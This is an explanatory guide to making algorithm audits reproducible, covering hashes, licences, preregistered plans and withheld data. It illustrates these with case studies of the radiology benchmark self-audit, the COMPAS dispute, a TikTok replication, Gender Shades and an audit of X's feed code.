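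The repository leaves out 43 GB of logs. Readers also can't tell from it exactly which version of each model produced the results, because the hosting services could change the model behind a name without notice. This makes a repeat audit harder to interpret, as does chance variation between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of agents and models, using three runs of each, and found that the one with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons. A different result in a repeat audit therefore doesn't show that the product has changed unless both audits include enough runs.

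### Hashes, fixed commits and permanent copies

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single score in a file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash. An outsider can calculate the hash of a downloaded file and compare it with the published one.

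A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the auditor published the hash, but the contents may have been wrong from the start. An auditor who controls both the file and the list of hashes can also replace them together, so it is safer to print the most important hashes in the report or deposit them with an independent archive.

The report should also give the identifier of the exact commit that produced its numbers. A label such as "v1.0" is easier to read, but the auditor can move it to a different commit. The whole repository can also disappear, as Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found when they tried to use the code from an earlier audit for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*.

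An archive such as Zenodo stores a fixed copy of a repository under a DOI, a permanent identifier that still works if the auditor's own site closes. The DOI in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) leads to version 1.2.0 of its repository, the version the paper describes, even if a newer one comes out. The outdated version 1.0.0 also remains public, so readers can see what the later version corrected.

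A permanent copy of the code is less useful if it doesn't match the analysis in the paper. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has its code on Zenodo, but that copy lacks four changes its authors made to the analysis for the paper. They list the changes in a separate bundle, which readers have to request.

### Licences

If a repository has no licence, copyright generally prevents outsiders from republishing or adapting its files, even though they can read them. Data and code usually need different licences. For *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), the planned licences are CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data with credit, and the similarly permissive MIT licence for the scripts.

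Auditors of chatbots also need to check whether they may publish the answers. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) includes a review of the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company z.ai as of July 2026. All three left ownership of the outputs with the user, and none prohibited publishing them as research data. However, z.ai restricted the use of its outputs for training other models, so the files containing them carry a notice. The terms may change, so an auditor should save a dated copy.

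### Plans registered in advance

If the auditor registers the analysis plan before testing, readers can see whether a reported gap comes from a planned comparison or one chosen afterwards. A registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a dated copy that the auditor can't alter. For the résumé screener, the plan would specify the 400 pairs, the cut-off of 70 and the comparison between names.

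Plans often have to change, for example because the product blocks the auditor's account. The auditor should then add a dated amendment rather than edit the original. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, registered every study that called an AI model, recorded planned departures as numbered amendments and named the two analyses that weren't registered. Five registered hypotheses failed by the rules Dong had set. Readers can trust the successful ones more because they can see the failures.

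The plan can also fix which files the auditor will publish, so that the auditor can't silently leave out an embarrassing one. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* fixed its list, along with the ledgers that would record deviations and attempts, before the main observations began.

Publishing the plan for an unannounced audit could warn the company about the tests. The auditor can instead register the plan privately and release it with the results, or publish only its hash.

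### The radiology study whose files described a different experiment

Mateusz Kozłowski tested how well AI models write reports on chest X-rays, then audited his own study in July 2026. The study compared two prompts, A and B, across five families of models. With 30 X-ray studies (examinations), the design required 300 reports. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, describes what the saved files showed:

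- All 60 Claude reports labelled A or B came from a third prompt, C. The main program tried to replace the default prompt, but the part that contacted Claude had already loaded its own copy and continued to use that.
- Four X-rays had black and white reversed, because the program didn't handle their file format correctly.
- The 30 examinations came from 28 patients, so they weren't 30 independent cases.
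- Only 297 reports had any content. One file was missing and two were empty, although the log marked the empty ones as "ok".
- The analysis deleted missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then cut all the lists to the same length. After the first gap, it was comparing results for different patients or findings.

Kozłowski could fix the last error by matching the results properly. The number of statistically significant differences, out of 45 comparisons, then rose from 26 to 27, or from 18 to 20 after a correction for multiple testing. But Claude had never received prompts A and B, so no calculation could show which of them worked better with Claude. He withdrew all the claims about the models' performance and the effect of the prompts.

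Kozłowski had corrected some model names and results in his manuscript, but the public archive on Zenodo still contained old names, tables and figures. It also lacked the code readers would have needed to work out which names were right.

An outsider who only recomputed the statistics could have confirmed the numbers without noticing that the experiment was not the intended one. Detecting the prompt error would have required the exact text that the program sent to Claude. Kozłowski hadn't saved it and had to infer the error from the code. He points out that checking a single request would have exposed the problem before the program produced 60 useless reports. This is why the specimen's `raw/` folder contains the text of each submission, not just a label such as "version A".

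The same person ran this study and audited it, and one small project can't show how common such errors are. But the mistakes are ordinary, and an auditor who sends thousands of prompts to a chatbot could easily make them.

Dong tested the limits of consistency checks more directly. A program checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the results files and logs they came from. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, though in two cases it didn't identify the actual fault. Dong knew the results were wrong from rerunning the underlying code. That may be impossible with a live product, because the product may have changed.

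### What auditors should withhold or delay

The fictitious résumés in the specimen contain no personal data, so the auditor can publish them all. When an audit uses real applicants, removing their names isn't enough to anonymize the data, because a person's employers, degrees and dates may still identify them. Some auditors also have to withhold a company's confidential code or data, as the auditors of pymetrics did.

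When the real data are restricted, a repository can include synthetic records, which are invented but have the same structure as the real ones. Outsiders can run the analysis code on them to check that it calculates correctly, but not that the real data give the reported result. For example, Kozłowski's corrected release includes 36 automated tests that use invented records and public files, but readers can't use it to reproduce the 27 and 20 significant comparisons because those depend on restricted hospital data.

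Another remedy is access on request. Zhou and colleagues published the code for all their experiments, but US health privacy law prevented them from releasing the hospital notes used in one of them. Readers can request the notes from the researchers who supplied them. *Frontier Lag* offers its 18,574 data records on request and publishes the file's hash so that recipients can confirm they have the same file. The hash doesn't guarantee that a request will be answered, and in medical research most private requests to authors for data have historically failed. An independent archive with written rules for access would be more reliable and would also prevent an auditor from refusing critics.

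*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators who can't release everything to state which alternatives they offer and what limits remain. Kozłowski does this by separating what anyone can verify, what a reviewer allowed to see the hospital data could verify, and what nobody can verify because he never saved it. The specimen's `WITHHELD` file should make the same distinctions.

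Some test inputs could help people misuse the product, such as wording that reliably gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm. The auditor can send these to the company first and publish them after a fixed period, whether or not the company has fixed the problem. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the test was fair. If the inputs would still be dangerous after that period, the auditor can instead publish the number of harmful answers, a description of each type of input and the grade for each answer.

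Outsiders can't easily check an audit's grades if the answers aren't published. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves the models' full responses out of its public files by default. Outsiders can reproduce its tables but can't reread a response unless they get access to a private archive or run the test again. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) publishes its labels and a program that recalculates the tables from them, but acknowledges that this doesn't verify the labels. In an ethics audit, the grades may be the weakest part of the evidence. In the study of ChatGPT and delusional thinking, for example, two human graders agreed only moderately. An auditor who can't publish every answer should at least let independent graders see a random sample.

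### Keeping some questions back

A company could train its product on the published test questions, or correct the answers to those questions alone. The product would then do well in a repeat audit without improving in general. To detect this, an auditor can divide the questions at random before testing, publish one half and keep the other private.

The auditor puts the private questions in a file and publishes its hash before the test begins. When the auditor later releases the file, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the auditor didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. If the file is short or predictable, someone could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random code to the file before hashing it.

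Suppose auditors publish half of their test questions and keep the other half private, and a chatbot answers 80% of each half correctly in the first audit. A year later, it answers 95% of the published questions correctly but only 82% of the private ones. The published questions have probably influenced the product, and the 82% is the better estimate of how it handles new questions.

Until the auditor releases the private half, outsiders can't check those questions or the grades. The hash can confirm that the questions haven't changed, but not that they are fair. The method also has a weakness specific to live products, because the company receives every question the auditor sends and may be able to keep it. Unless the company agrees not to use the questions, the auditor needs to write new ones for each audit and keep some that have never been sent to the product.

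### How many auditors publish their code and data

There doesn't appear to be any count of how many AI audits publish their code and data. The closest figures for auditors come from the 2022 survey in which only four of the 43 auditors asked for a link supplied any results. Related fields provide some more recent evidence:

- *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 33 of 177 studies involving language models (19%) had earned a badge for making their materials available. Others may have shared files without getting a badge. The share that reported how they had set up the model for generating answers rose from 31% in 2023 to 58% in 2025.
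- *Certifying Compressed Language Models* looked for the answers to individual test questions behind published claims about compressed models. None of the 16 eligible sources had released them for the relevant task.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced AI models often mention outside evaluators in their publications without naming them or explaining their methods in much detail. Some analyses suggest that the quality of this reporting has declined.

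In 2021, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, an early review of algorithm audits, identified replication as an important area for future work. Between August 2022 and September 2023, Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools available to auditors, from checklists to software for measuring bias. They also interviewed 35 people who worked on audits.

About 78% of the tools were open source, partly because the survey covered only publicly listed tools. But 30% of the tools for measuring a system's performance were proprietary, as were 42% of those for explaining a model's decisions. If an auditor uses a proprietary tool, outsiders may be unable to inspect the calculation or run it themselves. For this reason, several interviewees wanted auditors to publish their tools and data.

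Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for communicating an audit's results, both for visualising datasets, and no public registry of audit reports. Their catalogue is three years old, but *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later account of the same research that covers more than 400 tools, still describes a narrow focus on evaluation and a neglect of communication. Auditors don't need special software to publish a good repository, though. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, for example, used GitHub and ordinary text files.

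## What happened when others reran published audits

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, is probably the most closely checked audit of its kind. The journalists published their data and code, and the vendor, several academics and an economist working in his own time all examined them. COMPAS remains in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports a more recent check of its predictions for a county jail in New Mexico.

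### How ProPublica tested COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists started with the county's records of 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then looked for a new offence within two years of the score, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. For the main comparison they used 7,214 people, each of whom was supposed to have two years of records. They combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group because the vendor's guide stated that supervision agencies pay more attention to both.

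| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Didn't reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to be labelled low risk.

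ProPublica also used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

### The vendor's reply

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, analysed the same data and wrote a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the company's scores are racially biased. Its main argument was that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups, because about 60% of the people who received one went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white (the last row of the table). Northpointe considered the gap in error rates a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups with different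 levels of risk.

The critique also raised technical objections, some of which were easy to settle with the shared data. Northpointe objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, which lowered the rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants but increased the ratio between them. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded one error, in a separate analysis of violent reoffending. Four of the 10,985 people in that analysis had overlapping time periods, and removing them didn't change the result.

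ProPublica and Northpointe kept misunderstanding each other on the main point, partly because their measures are easy to confuse. In a general reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group were misclassified, against 23% of white defendants. Those are the percentages of people who didn't reoffend who were rated higher risk. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants in that group (349 of 854) were misclassified. ProPublica had mistakenly described Northpointe's measure, on which white defendants did slightly worse, while giving the figures for its own.

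### Why both sides' numbers could be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom reoffend. The number of them that the score correctly flags depends on its false negative rate (FNR):

$$\text{correct flags} = pN \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, there are 40 false flags for every 60 correct ones. In general:

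$$\text{false flags} = pN \times (1 - \text{FNR}) \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

To get the false positive rate (FPR), divide this by the number of people who didn't reoffend, which is (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels out, leaving Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the first term is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the score had had a positive predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

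To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping the positive predictive value at 63%, Northpointe's score would have had to miss 62% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. This trade-off was avoidable only if the score predicted perfectly or if both groups reoffended at the same rate.

The identity explains the gap, but the gap can still cause harm. If a judge jailed everyone in the higher-risk group for 30 days and released everyone else, Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who wouldn't have. Among people who would have reoffended, the difference would be 5.9 days. Chouldechova also checked whether longer criminal records accounted for the extra false positives. Among people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious crimes in the data, the racial gap remained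 even for those with few earlier offences.

ProPublica correctly identified which defendants were harmed by the score's mistakes, but Northpointe was right that unequal error rates don't show that the score rated equally risky people differently. Which finding matters more depends on whether a court uses high scores to keep people in jail or to offer them help, such as drug treatment.

Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests and charges, since nobody can count the crimes that police never discover. If the police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the 51% would be too high relative to the 39%. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overestimate how often Black defendants commit crimes, and no re-analysis of ProPublica's data can rule this out.

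### The sampling error that the reviewers missed

Three years after the original study, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data. Barenstein was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission but did this work independently. He plotted how many people in the file were scored in each week, rather than testing another definition of fairness.

ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. The journalists correctly removed people with later scores who hadn't reoffended, but kept those who had, so everyone in the file with a score from after the cut-off was a reoffender.

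There were 998 of these extra reoffenders. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein's corrected counts give the following rates:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
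| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's best-known finding still holds. The false positive rate didn't change because it is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend, and the mistake hadn't affected them. The false negative rate barely changed because the extra reoffenders had about the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. Chouldechova's argument also holds, since the two groups still reoffend at different rates.

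The positive predictive value fell when the data was corrected. Of the people labeled higher-risk, 48% didn't reoffend within two years, compared with 39% in the published data. ProPublica's mistake had made COMPAS look better at identifying future offenders than it was. It had also made low scores look less reliable than they were, since 24% of the people who had them reoffended, not 31%.

The correction somewhat weakened Northpointe's defence. In the published data, the groups' positive predictive values differed by 4 percentage points, or 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the corrected data, they differed by 6 points, or 2.7 standard errors. A higher-risk label therefore didn't mean quite the same thing for both groups. The difference disadvantaged white defendants, who reoffended less often than Black defendants with the same label.

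One of ProPublica's arguments also failed. In its general reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said that COMPAS overestimated risk for Black defendants, rating 59% as higher-risk when 51% reoffended, and underestimated it for white defendants, rating 35% as higher-risk when 39% reoffended. With Barenstein's counts, COMPAS rated 57% of Black defendants as higher-risk when 43% reoffended, and 32% of white defendants when 30% reoffended. The score therefore overestimated risk for both groups, though by much more for Black defendants.

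Northpointe's reviewers had a strong motive to look for mistakes and knew the subject well, but they missed this one, so some of the results in their critique were wrong too. Three other specialists who published a rebuttal of ProPublica also missed it, as did the many academics who used the file to test new definitions of fairness. They all assumed the file was correct and argued about what to calculate from it. Rerunning ProPublica's code on that file would have reproduced the inflated rate exactly. Barenstein could find the mistake because the file had a row for each person, with the date of the score.

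Barenstein deliberately kept his correction narrow. ProPublica had left out the last 756 people on its list without explaining why, and he left them out too so that the two sets of results would be comparable. He also did not rerun the regression that gave the 45% figure. He did try an earlier cut-off, to allow for time people had spent in prison, and got almost the same reoffending rate (36.3%).

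Others used the published data to ask questions that ProPublica hadn't. ProPublica had published error rates by race only for Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for instance, compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else. It presented its study as an answer to calls for independent audits of risk scores.

### What nobody could check about COMPAS

ProPublica had the scores but not the formula, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret. This matters most for the regression, because the journalists had to assume how the score depends on age to separate the effects of age and race. They sorted people into three broad age bands. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within a band, some of the effect of youth could have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

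In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how age actually affects Northpointe's risk scores. Northpointe's practitioner guide gave an equation in which each year of age changes the score by a fixed amount. Rudin and colleagues plotted each person's raw score against their age and looked at the lowest score at each age. People with these scores should have had nothing else raising their risk, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. The edge would have been straight if the equation were right, but it was curved.

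After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found that COMPAS didn't necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. They called ProPublica's regression result invalid. They also found that a model using only a person's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

These results are a good reason not to rely on the 45% figure, but they don't establish that the formula is neutral. Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. Some of the missing items could be closely related to race, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

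Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was only an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real formula may well treat age differently, and objected to the word "informal", writing "It is an equation!" The company also disputed some outsiders' description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, because most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score.

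The secrecy also prevents people from checking individual scores. Rudin and colleagues found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. They couldn't tell whether someone had typed in the wrong information, the software had made a mistake, or the scores were correct. Northpointe said the agencies using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and logic. Defendants, who have the strongest reason to look for errors, don't have that access.

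Rudin and colleagues point out that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. Outsiders could not check Northpointe's formula in the same way.

### TikTok: repeating an audit three and a half years later

Unlike ProPublica's file, which anyone can still download, the TikTok feed of 2021 is no longer available, so Mosnar and colleagues collected new data in January and February 2025. Their replication took five months and about nine person-months of work.

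Researchers set out to repeat two audits that had used sock-puppet accounts to study how TikTok chooses videos for its main feed, called For You. The audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), examined how much the feed changes when a user watches a video for longer, likes it, follows its creator or lives in a different country.

Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair were new and scrolled through the feed at the same time, but only one performed the action being tested, such as liking every video about pets, food or other chosen topics. Each account watched 250 videos per session for four sessions, about a day apart. If the two feeds diverged more than the feeds of two identical accounts, the researchers could attribute the difference to the action. They tested 17 scenarios, most of them only once.

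### What made the TikTok audits hard to repeat

Some obstacles came from the earlier researchers. Boeker and Urman had published their code but not a description of the database it needed, so the team had to work this out from the code. The link to the second audit's code did not work. The papers left out important details, such as how long the accounts should watch a video in some scenarios, and sometimes the paper and the code did not match.

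Mosnar and colleagues also found a design flaw in earlier work. In some tests, accounts had watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos. TikTok could reasonably have treated this as a sign that the user preferred the others. The team changed the viewing times to avoid repeating the flaw.

TikTok caused other problems. The first audit used accounts set up around an interest in a sports event from that year, but by 2025 hardly anyone was posting about it. About a quarter of the videos were now adverts and one in 20 were livestreams, and the script had to handle both. The structure of TikTok's web pages changed several times during the study and differed between countries.

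TikTok banned five accounts before the tests finished and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to stop testing there. The proxy servers used to make accounts appear to be in other countries may have caused some of the bans. The team found that some of these servers weren't where the provider claimed.

The most worrying problem emerged after the tests, when the researchers used their right under EU privacy law to request the data TikTok held about their automated accounts. The records of what the accounts had watched were almost perfect, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may therefore have ignored these actions when choosing videos.

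### Which TikTok findings changed

The earlier audits found that following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, and that watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. The earlier audits also found that watching beyond 75% of a video had little further effect, but in the new tests, watching videos four times had a much stronger effect than watching them once or twice.

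Feeds had apparently become more varied, too. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the first audit. But 36% of the videos matched the account's chosen topics, which was within the range of 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers had also changed the topics, the viewing times and the code, and people were posting different videos. The missing likes and follows may also explain why those actions seemed weak. The finding about watch time is more convincing than the ranking of the actions because TikTok did record what the accounts watched.

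The choice of metric also affected the ranking. Mosnar and colleagues first measured personalisation by video popularity, assuming that a personalised feed contains more niche videos with fewer views. Among accounts that liked or followed at random, average views fell by 67% between the first 125 videos and the last 125, compared with 18% for their partner accounts. Among accounts that watched random videos for longer, average views fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their partners. By this measure, liking and following had a strong effect and watching for longer had none.

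The researchers then compared the videos' hashtags. Accounts that watched some videos for longer now became one or two percentage points less similar to their partners, whereas accounts that liked random videos became about nine points more similar to theirs. By this second measure, watching mattered most. But a shift of one or two points is small, and most scenarios involved a single pair of accounts, so neither ranking is secure.

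Even the definition of a matching hashtag affected the results. A strict measure counted the share of hashtags that two videos had in common. By that measure, the feeds of most accounts outside the United States were roughly a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, or if one hashtag contained another, as "cutecat" contains "cat". By that measure, the American feeds were 80% to 90% similar to each other, and most other comparisons came out at around 65%. Location had an effect by both measures, but an auditor could describe it as very large using the first and moderate using the second.

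If the earlier teams had published the list of videos that TikTok recommended to their accounts, Mosnar and colleagues could also have applied both measures to the old data and worked out how much of the change was due to the measure. They have released their own data and code, so the next team can do this.

### Gender Shades: the same photographs a year later

An audit is much easier to repeat if the auditor can send the product the same inputs. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because earlier test sets contained mostly light-skinned people. They labelled each person's gender and skin type, then submitted the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the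 Chinese company that makes Face++.

In August 2018, a little over a year after the first tests, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini submitted the photographs again. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* hadn't named. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
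|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions, which made far fewer mistakes with darker-skinned women. The photographs were the same, so a different mix of faces can't explain the improvement the way it might have on TikTok.

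The repeat audit also checked the companies' own claims. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The photographs and settings weren't identical, so IBM's figure wasn't necessarily wrong, but customers who relied on it would have expected a much more accurate product.

### Did publicity cause the improvement?

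Raji and Buolamwini argued that naming the companies had put pressure on them to improve. The timing supports this, since the new versions came out within months of the audit. Error rates also fell most for the group the audit had found to be worst served. Amazon and Kairos, which hadn't faced the same publicity, still had high error rates.

The comparison has a serious gap, though, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017. Their error rates could have fallen by as much as IBM's, from a higher starting point. The contrast also depends mostly on Microsoft and Megvii. IBM, a named company, had a lower error rate on darker-skinned women (17.0%) than Kairos, an unnamed one (22.5%), but chance could explain the difference. The photographs included only about 270 darker-skinned women, and the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error if the two results are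 treated as independent.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the named companies their results before publication, which showed engineers exactly where the software was failing. A private report might have led to the same repairs without the publicity. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the report, auditors would have to test more companies, tell all of them about their errors and publicly name only some. That would mean withholding the other names from customers, which would be hard to justify.

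The audit very probably contributed to the improvement, although five companies don't amount to an experiment. IBM and Microsoft both responded to it publicly, and it is hard to see why three companies would otherwise have fixed the same neglected problem at about the same time.

Amazon reacted differently when the second study named it. It objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying a person, the task that concerned critics of its sales to the police. The second objection is correct, and the error rates in the table do not directly measure false identifications. Dozens of AI researchers still defended the study in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling the technology to the police.

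### Later doubts about fixing the error rate

Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and three colleagues reconsidered this kind of audit in *Saving Face* (2020) and warned that companies may fix only the task an auditor tested, or tune a product to whatever the auditor reveals about the test photographs. Companies that want more varied faces for training may also use people's photographs without consent. IBM, for example, had built a collection of about a million faces from Flickr photographs, and most of the people pictured didn't know about it.

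They also questioned whether greater accuracy is always an improvement. Software that recognises dark-skinned women more reliably makes it easier for the police or an employer to track them. An audit that reports only error rates can't show whether anyone should use the product.

The companies later did more than correct their errors. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police forces. Because of the protests, it is hard to say how much the audits influenced these decisions. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender classification feature, which *Gender Shades* had tested.

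## Reading code that a company has published

The vendor of COMPAS kept its formula secret, so outsiders had to infer it from defendants' scores. X, by contrast, published much of the code behind "For You", the feed users see when they open the app, in March 2023. Elon Musk, X's owner, said anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably be shown.

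Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested how much an outsider can learn from this code. They audited the version that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines.

### Working backwards from the feed

Reading that much code from start to finish isn't practical, and it would still leave out the many settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead start from the finished feed and work backwards, in five steps:

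1. List the features to inspect. They used X's help pages and posts by its staff to choose features such as paid verification and Grok, X's own language model. They didn't treat these statements as evidence of how the features work.
2. Find the code that assembles the feed, and follow its connections to each feature.
3. Check that the current product can reach the code. A repository may contain old code that nothing uses any more, which the auditor sets aside.
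4. Trace each piece of information that a feature uses back to its origin. The trail ends either inside the repository or at something X hasn't published.
5. Place each component in one of four tiers, and record every missing part as a "dead-end".

The tiers describe how much an outsider can learn about a component:

- Fully inspectable: the repository contains both the logic and the values it uses. One example is the formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100.
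- Parameter-dependent: the logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere. An auditor can see that the system lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, but not by how much.
- Interface only: the code requests an answer from another service, and the auditor can't see how that service produces it. Grok's labels are in this tier.
- Opaque: the code contains only a name. For instance, it refers to a table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into people's feeds, but doesn't show how X chooses them.

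Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude to search the code and trace references between files, then checked every claim themselves against one fixed commit.

### One reply's route to the feed

Suppose a user with a paid blue checkmark replies to a post, and the system is deciding whether to show the reply to someone who doesn't follow that user. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidates for the viewer's feed. The system drops it if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen, and an auditor can read these rules in full in the published code.

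The system then gets more information about the reply from other services, including the writer's verification status and, if the feature is on, Grok's labels. A model called Navi uses this information to estimate the probability that the viewer will engage with the reply in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or answering it. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

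$$\text{base score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_{15}p_{15}$$

Navi is only an interface, and the weights depend on parameters. Next, the system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the writer, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the base score. If nothing else adjusted their scores, the reply would need a base score about 1.8 times as high as that of an original post from a followed account to rank equally.

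Finally, four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The system combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as adverts and suggested accounts to follow.

The two factors of 0.75 are default values, which X can override in the live product. All 30 ranking weights default to zero, which would give every post the same base score of zero. X must therefore use other weights in practice, and it may well have changed the 0.75 factors too.

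An auditor can learn a little more from the permitted range of each weight. X can set the weight for a predicted complaint about a post anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so a likely complaint can't raise the post's score. But 22 of the weights can be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell from the code whether the kinds of engagement they apply to raise or lower a post's score.

### The 13 missing parts

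Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that the feed depends on needs something X hadn't published:

| Missing part | Tier | What outsiders can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the main ranking model | Interface only | How it scores posts, and how much paid verification counts |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Interface only | Whether X uses it, and how it ranks posts |
| Services that compare posts with a viewer's interests | Interface only | How those interests affect ranking |
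| Settings and data for the reputation score | Parameter-dependent | How reputation affects ranking |
| Grok's prompts and model | Interface only | How Grok labels a post |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Opaque | The full set of labels, including the political ones |
| Identifiers for Grok's topics | Interface only | Which topic each score refers to |
| Source of the evergreen table | Opaque | What makes a post "evergreen" |
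| Contents of the evergreen video index | Interface only | Which videos the system can retrieve regardless of age |
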